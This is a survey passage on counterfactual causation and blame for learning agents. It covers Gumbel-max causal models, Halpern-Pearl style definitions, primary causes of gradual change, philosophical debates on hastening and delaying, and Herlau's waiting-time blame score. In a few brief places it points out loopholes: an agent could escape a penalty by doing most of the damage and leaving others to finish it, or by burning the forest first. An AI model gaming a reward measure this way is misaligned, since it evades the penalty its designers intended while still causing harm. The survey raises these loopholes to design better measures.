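A replay needs the functions *g*, but a Markov decision process supplies only probabilities. Suppose the agent stays at home and the pyromaniac strikes at step 4. Would the pyromaniac also have struck at step 4 if the agent had camped safely? The probability of a strike is 0.1 in both cases. If the same random number determines the strike whatever the agent does, the pyromaniac would certainly have struck. If each of the agent's choices has a separate random number, the probability is only 10%. Both models produce exactly the same data, so we can't learn which is right by running more episodes. Statisticians call a counterfactual probability like this one non-identifiable.

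*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes. The agent took one action, outcome 2 occurred, and we want to know what would have happened under another action.

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
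| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to build a causal model is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome whose interval contains the number occurs. If we arrange the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, because outcome 2 occurred. Under the alternative action, outcome 3 occupies that interval, so outcome 3 would have occurred. But if we arrange them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 occupies the interval and would have occurred instead.

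The choice of order can determine whether the agent is to blame. If the forest burns in outcomes 2 and 3 but survives in outcome 4, the forest would have burned anyway in the first model, whereas the agent's action is a but-for cause of the fire in the second.

Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unreasonable. The alternative action leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and lowers that of outcome 3, so it would be strange for that action to turn outcome 2 into outcome 3. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows the result to change from one outcome to another only if the alternative action multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the old outcome's. The factors are 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result must be either 2 or 4.

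The Gumbel-max model meets this condition. For each outcome, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the outcome's probability. The outcome with the highest total occurs. In a replay, we keep the random numbers consistent with what happened and change only the probabilities. In the example, the replay has about a 77% chance of giving outcome 2 again and about a 23% chance of giving outcome 4, so the agent's action would have only about a 23% chance of being a but-for cause of the fire.

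The Gumbel-max assumption gives a definite answer for any set of probabilities, but Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish it from other models that fit. Triantafyllou and colleagues use it in their experiments and acknowledge that the choice of model can greatly affect which actions count as causes.

More recent work has criticised the assumption and tried to do without it. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a process that moved from state 0 to state 1 when it could also have moved to state 2. They ask what would have happened if it had started that step in state 1, from which it moves to state 2 with a probability of 0.6 and to state 0 otherwise. Across all the models that fit, the counterfactual probability of state 2 ranges from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that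 state 2 was possible in the actual run and did not occur, which gives little reason to raise its probability above 0.6.

They therefore add a second condition, counterfactual monotonicity. It requires the counterfactual probability of the outcome that occurred to be no lower than its ordinary probability, and that of any other possible outcome to be no higher. With both conditions, the answer in this example is exactly 0.6. In other cases the method returns a range. Lally and colleagues derive formulas for the ends of the range, because searching for them would be infeasible. With 10 states and 4 actions, the noise at a single step has 10^40 possible values. But the narrow ranges depend on the two conditions, and the data cannot confirm those either.

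The probabilities are usually estimates. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each probability with an interval and calculate ranges that hold for every value in the interval and every causal model that meets the two conditions. They then look for the smallest set of changes to the agent's actions that would have achieved a given expected reward in all of these cases. For example, the method would not accept a different dose at one step by itself if that dose would have saved the patient according to the best estimate but not according to another estimate that the data also support. This is a high standard of proof for blame. It protects the agent from blame that depends on a particular choice of model, but it also clears a guilty agent if it is blameless under even one admissible model.

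None of these methods helps if the model leaves out something important. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, whose doctors followed a nearly optimal policy. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, estimated a model from the remaining data and trained a new policy on it. In about a tenth of the cases, the patient had died but, according to the replay, would most likely have survived under the new policy. But the new policy was much worse than the doctors'. It stopped treating one patient while their glucose was dangerously low, and the replay still showed a quick discharge from hospital. A system that assigned blame automatically would have held the doctors responsible for such deaths. Oberst and Sontag intended their method for the much safer purpose of selecting cases for experts to review.

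### Two poisonings

Even with a known model and known noise, the HP definitions can give odd results when agents respond to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with two stories.

In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If we change only the first action, the assassin finds clean water at the second chance and poisons it, so the victim still dies. To save the victim, we have to replace the first action and prevent poisoning at the second chance. The but-for test therefore gives a strange joint cause: the assassin poisoned the water the first time *and did not poison it the second time*. The modified HP definition avoids this by holding fixed the fact that the assassin did nothing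 at the second chance, so only the first action counts as the cause.

In the second story, a bodyguard expects a poisoning and can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The assassin's act passes the but-for test, since poison in the water would have been harmless. But under the modified HP definition, the bodyguard's act is also a cause. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there, the victim lives. This seems unfair to the bodyguard, because the assassin would have switched to the water.

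Assumptions about what is normal do not help here. Given the assassin's aims, it is abnormal for the poison and the antidote to end up in the same drink. But the victim survives only if they do, so if we exclude that possibility, nobody's action is a cause of the death.

Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that a definition must take into account what each agent knew when it acted. Their own definition starts with a set of actions that together pass the but-for test, with no unnecessary members, and a set of replacements that would have prevented the outcome. It then divides the actions into two groups:

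- An action belongs to the cause if the agent's information state at that step is the same in the replay as in the actual run.
- An action belongs to the contingency if the agent's information state is different.

In the first story, the set consists of the assassin's behaviour at both chances. At the second chance, the assassin finds poisoned water in the actual run and clean water in the replay, so doing nothing there is only a contingency. In the second story, changing the assassin's act alone saves the victim. A set that also included the bodyguard's act would have an unnecessary member, so the bodyguard is not a cause.

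| Story | But-for test | Modified HP definition | Information-state definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin with two chances | Poisoning at the first chance together with not poisoning at the second | Poisoning at the first chance | Poisoning at the first chance |
| Bodyguard and antidote | Poisoning the wine | Poisoning the wine; also putting the antidote in the water | Poisoning the wine |

The new definition does not solve every problem of this kind. Triantafyllou and colleagues begin their paper with an older puzzle, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added an antidote. The victim was never in danger, yet under both the HP definitions and the new one, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. The victim dies only if we remove the antidote and keep the poison. Removing the antidote changes the assassin's information, so under the new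 definition the poison is the contingency and the antidote is the cause. We still need an assumption about normality to exclude this result.

The results also depend on how much memory we attribute to an agent. If an agent remembers everything it has done, changing an early action alters its information state at every later step. No cause can then include two of its actions, because the later one always becomes a contingency. If the agent has a short memory, the same cause can include both actions. Designers usually choose what goes into a learning agent's information state with performance in mind, but their choice would also affect which actions the agent could be blamed for.

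We can apply the definition to the camping example by treating the pyromaniac as a second agent. Suppose the agent burns the forest at step 3, and the pyromaniac arrives at step 9, finds only ashes and goes away. If the agent had camped safely, the pyromaniac would have found a standing forest and burned it. The forest survives only if we also keep the pyromaniac from acting. Because the pyromaniac's information is different in the replay, this intervention counts as a contingency, and the agent's choice is a cause by itself. The definition agrees with Herlau's verdict, and we don't have to pretend that the pyromaniac would have stayed away.

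But the result changes if the pyromaniac throws a match at step 9 without looking. The pyromaniac's information is now the same in both runs, so the match becomes part of the cause alongside the agent's choice. The agent alone burned the forest in both versions, and it is hard to see why its guilt should depend on whether the pyromaniac looked before throwing a match into a forest that had already burned.

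### Causes of gradual change

Many harms build up gradually after the action that leads to them. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines causes for such cases in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A situation in this logic is the history of all actions so far. The paper uses a version in which quantities can also change continuously between actions, at rates that depend on current conditions.

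Their example is a nuclear power plant whose core heats up by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. We want to know what caused the temperature to reach 1,000 degrees.

| Time in seconds | Event | Temperature at that time | Increase per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
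| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The temperature reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last action before that was measuring the radiation, which had no effect on the temperature. To avoid counting this action as the cause, the definition works backwards in two steps. The first step is to find the earliest situation by the end of which the effect has occurred and after which it persists. Here, that situation lasts from 20 to 26 seconds. The second step is to identify the conditions that controlled the temperature during that situation, a ruptured pipe and a failed cooling system, and to find the action that brought this combination about. The primary cause is therefore the failure of the cooling system at 15 seconds. Khan and colleagues prove that there is never more than one primary cause.

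This uniqueness makes the verdict depend heavily on the order of events. If the cooling system fails at 5 seconds and the pipe ruptures at 15, the temperature reaches 1,000 degrees at 20 seconds and the rupture is the primary cause, even though the cooling failure alone has already raised the temperature by 550 of the necessary 1,050 degrees. A learning agent that lost reward only for primary causes could therefore avoid the penalty by doing most of the damage and leaving somebody else to finish it.

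There may also be no primary cause, because the conditions that produce the effect can hold from the start. An agent that watches a smouldering forest burn down would therefore not be a primary cause of the fire, even if it could have put the fire out. In the unrolled model, by contrast, doing nothing is one of the agent's possible actions and can be a cause. Khan and colleagues consider only primary causes of simple conditions on one quantity, so they do not address indirect causes. They also consider only sequences in which no two actions happen together, which excludes two people lighting fires at the same moment.

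Khan and colleagues connect their definition to the but-for test by removing the primary cause from the sequence and checking whether the effect still occurs. If it does, they find the new primary cause, remove that too, and repeat until none is left. They prove that, if none of the relevant conditions held at the start, the effect then disappears or the sequence becomes impossible, as when it includes repairing a pipe that never ruptured. They do not claim that this proves the definition correct, since a definition that always named the last action would pass the same test.

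In the example, removing the cooling failure is enough to prevent overheating. The ruptured pipe alone heats the core to only 685 degrees before the repair at 26 seconds. But if the repair comes at 40 seconds, the core reaches 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds from the rupture alone. The cooling failure is still the primary cause in that case, although it only made the core overheat 13 seconds sooner.

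## Whether hastening or delaying an event counts as causing it

Albert's fire changes only when the forest burns, since the pyromaniac would have burned it later. Similarly, the cooling failure only makes the core overheat 13 seconds early. Most people would still call both events causes. But when an event delays something, most people say it is not a cause. Philosophers disagree about what explains this difference and whether it is more than a habit of speech.

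### The April rain

*Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) introduced the standard example. Heavy rain falls on a forest in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. The forest is too wet to burn in May, but in June lightning sets it alight. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain delayed the fire by a month, yet nobody would say that the rain caused the fire.

Now suppose that April is dry and lightning burns the forest in May, when it would otherwise have burned in June. This lightning also changed the date by a month, and everybody would say it caused the fire. As Bennett points out, when we judge that lightning caused a fire, we don't ask whether the forest would have burned later anyway. The same is true of many other causes, most obviously causes of death, since everyone dies eventually.

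Bennett offers a simple test of how strong this asymmetry is. Somebody's movement affected when a stone fell off a wall, and you have to guess whether well-informed observers would say that the movement caused the fall. You have no basis for a guess until you learn whether the movement made the stone fall earlier or later, and then you can make a good one.

### When is it still the same fire?

The simplest counterfactual theory of causation is the but-for test. To apply it to the rain, we have to know whether a fire in May would have been the same event as the fire in June. The table shows what follows from each answer.

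| Could the same fire have occurred at another time? | April rain, which delays the fire | May lightning, which hastens it |
|---|---|---|
| No | Cause | Cause |
| Yes, earlier or later | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Yes, but only earlier | Not a cause | Cause |

Only the last row agrees with what people say, but Bennett shows that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose a man is standing on a wall that a wrecking ball is about to hit, with a pebble in front of him. Either he kicks the pebble off, or his friend pushes him, so that his kick misses and the ball knocks the pebble off a few seconds later. If either of these had not happened, the other would have.

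Suppose a man is about to kick a pebble that would otherwise fall later. If he kicks it, the kick causes its fall. On the counterfactual theory, this means that the fall would not have occurred without the kick, so the later fall would have been a different event. If his friend instead pushes him and prevents the kick, the push merely delays the fall and does not cause it. On the theory, this means that the same fall would have occurred without the push, so the earlier fall would have been the same event. Together, the theory and these two causal judgments imply that the earlier and later falls are both the same event and different events.

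One possible solution is to apply the rule only to actual events, so that none of them could have occurred later than it did. Bennett replies that we also need to think about causes when we do not yet know what will happen, such as when deciding what to do. We also want to say that if the friend had not pushed, the kick would have caused a fall, and the restricted rule does not support this.

Another way out is to replace identity with resemblance. The earlier fall could then count as a version of the later one, but not vice versa. Bennett accepts this kind of approach for people and objects, but thinks that here it would be too lopsided, and too obviously designed to save the theory, to believe.

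Bennett's own proposal avoids the question of which fires count as the same fire. He suggests that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time rather than later or never. Lightning in May does this, but rain in April does not. Bennett was not certain that this is part of what "cause" means, since it might instead reflect a general fact about how the world works, but he thought the counterfactual theory was in trouble either way. Lewis (2000) notes in *Causation as Influence* that Bennett later reconsidered and rejected the asymmetry between hastening and delaying.

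### The trip and the antidote

Bennett knew that some delayers are causes. In one of his examples, a massage dislodges a blood clot that would have killed a patient within ten minutes, but also starts a process that kills him two hours later. Bennett dismissed such cases as unimportant complications. The philosopher Penelope Mackie discussed other cases that are harder to dismiss, because they include hasteners that are not causes.

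In one case, Suzy plans to visit Greece in October, but her university changes its October teaching timetable and she can't go then, so she goes in September instead. The change brought her trip forward, but it would be odd to say that it caused the trip. In another case, a snake bites Billy, and a hospital gives him an antidote. He dies from a reaction to the antidote twelve hours after the bite, whereas the poison would have killed him after two. The antidote caused his death, even though it also delayed his death by ten hours.

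In a third case, Suzy switches a train to the shorter of two tracks, and it arrives at noon instead of 12:05. Her action seems irrelevant to the fact that it arrived.

| Possible cause | Event | Actual time | Time without the possible cause | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May lightning | Forest fire | May | June | Cause |
| April rain | Forest fire | June | May | Not a cause |
| Timetable change | Suzy's trip | September | October | Not a cause |
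| Antidote | Billy's death | 12 hours after the bite | 2 hours after the bite | Cause |
| Switching tracks | Train's arrival | 12:00 | 12:05 | Not a cause |

Bennett's formula is right about the lightning and the rain but wrong about the other three. Under the formula, the timetable change counts as a cause of Suzy's trip, because it made her travel in September rather than later, and switching the train counts as a cause of its arrival. The antidote does not count under it as a cause of Billy's death, because it did not make him die at twelve hours rather than later or never.

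### Fragile events and influence

David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory was Bennett's main target, had already considered how much an event could change and remain the same event. In *Causation PS*, a 1986 postscript to his original paper, he calls an event fragile if a change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event. The smaller the change needed, the more fragile the event. He thinks our standards of fragility are vague and vary with the conversation. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance, or that they should have cancelled it and held another one later, and mean the same thing.

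On this view, "the June fire" can refer to a fragile event that had to happen in June or to a more robust one that could have happened in May. Only the fragile fire depended on the rain, which explains why the rain can seem like a cause if we focus on the forest having burned in June.

Lewis objects that treating every effect as extremely fragile would produce far too many causes, although it would also solve the problem of Suzy and Billy's rocks. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken a moment later, which would have been a different breaking. But suppose a man eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison slightly, so without the dinner he would have died a slightly different death, and the dinner counts as a cause of his death. If eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner and a ninth holds his fire, the ninth also counts as a cause,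 because one more bullet would have made the death slightly different. To exclude these causes while keeping Suzy's throw, we would need to switch between a strict standard and a lenient one, and Lewis did not know of any rule for doing so.

By 2000 Lewis preferred to leave the identity of events open and ask directly what affects their timing. L. A. Paul had proposed in 1998 that an event depends on a cause if, without the cause, it would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Like Bennett's similar formula, this counts hasteners as causes but not delayers. Lewis changed "later" to "at a different time" so that delayers count too, and reported that Paul agreed.

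Lewis later also considered how the effect occurs, and small changes in the cause as well as its absence. In his final definition, *C* influences *E* if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of *C* would have made a difference to whether, when or how *E* occurred. *C* causes *E* if a chain of such influences leads from *C* to *E*.

If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown it sooner or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The definition also handles a case in which neither candidate cause comes too late. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance. Either order alone would have made them advance, but they obey the major when the orders conflict. By this definition, the major's order is the cause, because the soldiers would have retreated if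 he had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

Without the April rain, the forest would have burned in May. The rain therefore influences the fire, so Lewis counts it as a cause. He gives three reasons why people resist conclusions like this.

One reason is that a delayer often works by double prevention, preventing something that would have prevented the effect. Lewis illustrates this in the longer version of *Causation As Influence* with a fighter pilot who shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber. The bombing depends on the pilot's action, although he never touched the bomber or its target. Similarly, the rain prevents a fire in May that would have left nothing to burn in June. If we assume that the rain cannot both prevent a fire and cause one, we say only that it prevented one.

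Another reason is that we may confuse what usually happens with what happened on this occasion. Rain usually prevents fires, so it sounds wrong to call it the cause of one. Lewis makes this point about conflicts in which one side makes a move and the other side wins by responding to it. Such a move usually helps the side that makes it, but he thinks that in these cases it helps to cause that side's defeat.

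Finally, the forest would have burned without the rain, so the rain seems not to have mattered. Lewis replies that anyone who accepts pre-empting causes, such as Suzy's throw, already allows that an effect could have happened without its cause.

These explanations are less convincing for the antidote. It prevented an early death, antidotes usually save lives, and Billy would have died without it, so people should be just as reluctant to say that it killed him, but they aren't. Lewis could reply that the antidote also killed Billy by a direct process, whereas the rain did nothing to the forest in June except leave it standing. That may be correct, but then the rain and the antidote differ in how they produced their effects, which his definition of influence leaves out.

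### Preventing and closing off options

Mackie thought the asymmetry arises because hastening and delaying relate differently to preventing. The rain contributes to a fire in June only by preventing one in May. The May lightning also prevents a fire in June, but only by burning the forest first. It seems natural to describe the rain as a preventer and the lightning as a cause, because that is what each does first.

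The order in which preventing and causing occur also explains the timetable and antidote cases better than the order of the dates does. The timetable change hastened Suzy's trip by preventing her from going in October, so it resembles the rain more than the lightning. The antidote prevented one death but brought about another through its effect on Billy's body, so it is not merely a preventer. This idea explains the train case less well, because Suzy's action sends the train along one track and keeps it off the other at the same moment.

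Mackie was still inclined to think that delayers, including the rain, are always causes of what they delay, and that it is only unnatural to describe them that way. Bennett had already objected to explanations of this kind. Suppose a nurse's therapy postpones a patient's stroke by a month. Someone might claim that the therapy literally caused the stroke, but that we avoid saying so because it would suggest that the nurse had done something bad. Bennett asks why it would suggest this unless "caused" already means something like "hastened". One could answer that hasteners are much more common than delayers, so people assume that any change in timing is a hastening, but Bennett says this is plainly false.

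Jonathan Schaffer suggests a different answer, which is that we think of ourselves as agents who intervene in events. A hastener removes opportunities to intervene, while a delayer adds them, and we notice the removal more because it is final. Once lightning has burned the forest in May, nobody can protect it before the June storm, whereas rain that delays the fire from May to June gives people another month to cut firebreaks.

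This explanation answers Bennett's challenge because it doesn't depend on how common hasteners are, but two cases count against it. The timetable change should feel like a cause, since it left Suzy less time to cancel her trip, but it doesn't. The antidote does feel like a cause, even though it gave the doctors ten more hours to save Billy. Any explanation based only on whether the event happened earlier or later will have the same problem.

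### How easily the event could have failed to occur

Caroline Touborg has proposed an explanation that does not depend on whether the event was hastened or delayed. She calls an event secure at a given time if only a very different situation at that time would have prevented it. A goal from a difficult free kick is insecure when the player strikes the ball, because a slightly different touch would have sent it wide. A goal scored in training with no goalkeeper is much more secure.

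According to Touborg, we judge *C* to be a cause of *E* only if *E* would have been less secure without *C*, measured at the time *C* happens. If *E* would have been more secure without *C*, we say that *E* happened in spite of *C*. If *C* makes no difference to the security of *E*, we regard *C* as irrelevant.

We can apply this by counting what would have to change to prevent each event:

- **May lightning:** To save the forest, we would have to remove the lightning in both May and June. Without the May lightning, removing the June lightning would be enough. The fire is more secure because of the May lightning, so the lightning can be a cause.
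- **April rain:** After the rain, removing the June lightning is enough to save the forest. Without the rain, we would have to remove the May lightning too. The fire is less secure because of the rain, so it happens in spite of the rain.
- **Timetable change:** After the change, Suzy will miss her trip if something comes up in September. Without the change, she could still go in October. She goes in spite of the change.
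- **Antidote:** Both the antidote and the poison can now kill Billy. Without the antidote, only the poison could. His death is more secure because of the antidote, so the antidote can be a cause.
- **Switching tracks:** If both tracks are equally reliable, the train is just as likely to be stopped on either. The switch is irrelevant to its arrival.

These verdicts all agree with the usual judgements. Touborg can also explain why hasteners are usually causes. An obvious way to hasten an event is to add a faster cause, as when Suzy throws a rock at a window that Billy would have broken later. An obvious way to delay it is to block the faster cause, such as by stopping Suzy. The awkward cases reverse this pattern. The timetable change hastened the trip by blocking the option that Suzy preferred, and the antidote delayed Billy's death by replacing a fast cause with a slow one.

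However, the result for the antidote changes if it is harmless to almost everyone and Billy reacts to it only because of a tiny peculiarity in his blood. A very small change would then have saved him once he had the antidote, whereas the untreated poison would certainly have killed him. The antidote now seems to make his death less secure, so on Touborg's account he died in spite of it. But the antidote still killed him, and its usual safety seems irrelevant to that.

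Touborg's account also has practical limits, because she considers only worlds with deterministic laws and gives no unit for the degrees of security she compares. She proposes greater security as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a judgement of causation, so it cannot replace a definition of cause.

### Timing without causation, and causation without timing

A measure of only how far one event moves another in time cannot identify causes. If it counts only hasteners, it correctly excludes the April rain, but it includes the timetable change and the train switch and misses the antidote. If it also counts delayers, it includes the antidote, but also the rain and even the victim's dinner. Ignoring small differences would exclude the dinner, but it could also exclude Suzy's throw if Billy's rock was only just behind hers. Lewis recognises this difficulty and suggests comparing the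 differences with each other instead of using a fixed limit. Suzy's throw may make only a tiny difference, but it can still be much larger than the difference Billy's makes.

A cause can leave the time of its effect unchanged. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul describe two signals travelling towards a neuron, either of which would make it fire. The first to arrive makes it fire, and also slows the second, which would otherwise have arrived at exactly the time the first does. Similarly, suppose Suzy's rock hits the bottle after two seconds and slows Billy's rock as it passes through the air. If Billy's rock would have taken two seconds by itself, Suzy's rock still broke the bottle, even though her throw made no difference to when it broke, or to how it broke if the rocks were alike.

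Lewis's definition of influence can probably handle this case, because if Suzy had thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have broken sooner. Comparing her throw with no throw at all would miss the connection.

The size of the change in timing is not a good measure of a cause's strength, because it depends partly on how slow the alternatives were. Suzy's throw may have broken the bottle only a tenth of a second before Billy's would have, but nobody would say that she only slightly caused it to break. If Billy had been absent, the bottle would never have broken without Suzy's throw, so the change in timing would have no finite size, even though her rock would have done exactly the same thing to the bottle.

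How far a cause brings an event forward depends on what we imagine in its place. Without the May lightning, the fire would have started a month later. If the lightning had instead struck a day later, the fire would have started a day later. A measure of timing therefore has to specify the alternative. Lewis notes that the smallest possible change to a cause often leaves its effects almost as they were, which is why we usually imagine the cause completely absent.

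There may be no single relation that such a measure ought to capture. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, points out that everyone in the debate agrees that without the April rain, the forest would have had a fire in May and none in June. Bennett, Paul and Lewis disagree only about whether to call the rain a cause, and Hitchcock thinks this question wrongly assumes that there is just one causal relation. For example, an event can belong to a chain that leads to an effect without making the effect more likely overall. He recommends studying these relations separately instead of arguing about which of them is causation.

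On this view, a change in timing is worth measuring, but we need a separate test to find out whether one event produced another. In Billy's case, that test would show that the antidote killed him, even though measuring the timing would also show that it let him live ten hours longer. Both facts would matter to anyone judging the doctor who gave it to him.

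## Measuring blame by how far an action brought the event forward

In the camping example, Herlau's proposed timing score applies to each cause of the fire, not to the fire itself. The agent calculates how long it could have delayed its own unsafe camping and how long it could have delayed the pyromaniac's act.

### Why the chance of an event is not enough

Herlau rejects probability as a measure of control because it can understate or overstate what the agent can influence. Suppose a careful camper's fire has a 1% chance of spreading at each step and a careless camper's has a 50% chance. Over 500 steps, the careful camper has a 99.3% chance of burning down the forest and the careless one almost exactly 100%. These probabilities hardly differ, although the careless camper usually burns the forest down within two steps.

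In the pyromaniac example, the error would perversely put the blame on the agent for camping safely, because doing so raises the chance of the pyromaniac's act from almost 0 to 1 compared with burning the forest at once. The agent could avoid this blame by burning the forest down first.

Waiting time is a better measure in both cases. If an event has probability *p* at each step, and we count the present step as zero, the average wait is (1 − *p*)/*p* steps. That is 99 steps for the careful campfire and 1 for the careless one. The pyromaniac, who strikes with probability 0.1 at each step, takes 9 steps on average whether or not the agent has burned the forest, provided that we keep counting steps after the episode ends. The agent never observes those later steps, so Herlau has to supply a guess about them.

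### A ratio of waiting times

Herlau starts with a tentative score. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the waiting time for the event if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *L*(*s*) be the longest waiting time that any action in that state would give. The score is

1 − *T*(*s*, *a*) / *L*(*s*).

An action that delays the event as long as possible scores 0, and one that makes it happen immediately scores 1. Suppose the pyromaniac is walking to the forest and will arrive in 20 steps by the road, or in 5 by a shortcut. Pointing out the shortcut scores 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 for the pyromaniac's arrival, and saying nothing scores 0.

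If choosing the unsafe site always takes effect, the waiting time after that choice is 0. The score for the agent's own unsafe camping is then 1, whether the agent could have put it off for two steps or two thousand. Scores between 0 and 1 arise only for events that depend partly on chance or on somebody else.

The tentative score does not take earlier actions into account. Herlau points out that a catastrophic act can come several steps before its effect, and that faultless behaviour in between should not excuse it. But blame should not simply accumulate either. For example, a usually reckless driver who has an accident on a day when he is driving safely should not be blamed for it.

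### Keeping a record of the longest wait

To deal with both cases, Herlau keeps a running record of the longest waiting time that has been open to the agent. At the first step, the record *R*₀ is simply *L*(*s*₀). After that,

*R*ₜ = max(*R*ₜ₋₁ − 1, *L*(*s*ₜ)).

The record goes down by one at each step because one step has passed, but it goes up again if the agent reaches a state where it could delay the event for longer. (The printed equation changes the name of the event halfway through and omits the condition on its second line, but the meaning is clear.) The final score replaces the longest wait now available with the record:

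*B*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = 1 − *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) / *R*ₜ.

The figures in the rest of this section are not from Herlau's paper, which gives no numerical example of the record. Suppose the road takes 100 steps and the short cut takes 5. The agent points out the short cut at step 0 and can do nothing about the pyromaniac afterwards.

| Step | Steps until arrival | Longest wait now available | Record | Tentative score | Final score |
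|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 99 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 98 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 97 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | Undefined (0/0) | 1 |

The tentative score stops reflecting the agent's act after one step, because by then every available action is equally useless, while the final score continues to reflect it until the pyromaniac arrives.

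Now suppose that at step 2 the agent can lock a gate across the shortcut, which would send the pyromaniac back to the road for another 100 steps. The longest available wait is 100 steps again, which raises the record from 98 to 100. If the agent locks the gate, it scores 1 − 100/100 = 0 and its earlier act no longer counts. If it leaves the gate open, it scores 1 − 3/100 = 0.97. If the gate delayed the pyromaniac by only 50 steps, the record would stay at 98, and locking the gate would reduce the score to 0.49.

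### Small and large changes in timing

An action that moves an event from one step away to the present step scores 1. An action that moves it from 100 steps away to 50 scores only 0.5, although it removes fifty times as much time for someone to intervene.

One advantage of a ratio is that the score can stay the same when the steps are shorter. If we divide every step into ten, waits of 100 and 50 become 1,000 and 500, and the score is still 0.5. The score of 1 is partly an effect of coarse steps, since a wait of zero means any time within the current step. Measured in the shorter steps, the same change might be from 15 to 5, which scores 0.67.

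More seriously, the final score gives full blame for any hastening at all when events run on a fixed timetable. Herlau's algorithm calculates blame only when the episode ends with a fire, and by then the record has altered the score. Suppose the agent brings the pyromaniac's arrival forward from step 100 to step 50. When the pyromaniac arrives, the waiting time is 0 and the record is 50, so the score has risen from 0.5 to 1. If the agent had brought the arrival forward by only one step, to step 99, the record would be 1 and the score would also be 1. If the agent hastened nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which a programmer would have to define as 0.

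If the event depends on chance, blame can fade instead. Suppose the agent permanently reduces the average wait for a wildfire from 100 steps to 50. It scores 0.5 at first, but the record then falls by one at each step while the average wait stays at 50. The score drops to 0.33 after 25 steps and to 0 after 50. There is a 37% chance that the forest is still standing by then. If it is, the agent gets no blame when the forest burns, even though it roughly doubled the danger. Subtracting one from the record at each step makes sense for a countdown but not for a constant risk, because an average wait of 100 steps is still 100 after 25 steps without a fire.

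One fix is to count the steps lost instead of taking a ratio. *Quantifying Harm* likewise defines harm as a difference between how well off somebody is and how well off they could have been. On a fixed timetable, the number of steps lost does not change as the event approaches. Dividing it by a fixed span, such as 100 steps, gives 0.01 for a change from 1 step to 0 and 0.5 for a change from 100 to 50. The blame for a permanent danger would still fade unless the agent also kept its count of lost steps until a later action regained them. The designer would then have to decide whether good luck, as well as good behaviour, can remove the blame.

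The larger problem is that an agent would get almost no blame for killing somebody who was about to die anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The paper's definition counts the heart attack as harming him, as its authors intend, because it compares his being dead with his being alive. If harm were measured by lost time, it would amount to one millisecond.

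Another repair is to discount the event by how many steps away it is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how to stop learning agents from disrupting their surroundings more than a task requires. They measure how easily an agent can reach a state by giving a state *k* steps away a value of γ^*k*. We can value an unwanted event the same way and define blame as the amount by which an action raises that value. With γ at 0.99, moving the event from 1 step away to 0 scores 0.01, and moving it from 100 to 50 scores 0.24.

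Discounting also handles events that the agent could have prevented forever. For these events, the longest wait in Herlau's ratio is infinite, so an act that makes the event happen in 10,000 steps scores the same as one that makes it happen now. With discounting, the first act scores almost nothing and the second scores 1. The drawback is that the weight given to distant harm now depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, bringing a disaster forward from 1,000 steps away to 500 scores less than 0.01, which is too little for an agent whose steps last a second.

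### The caution parameter

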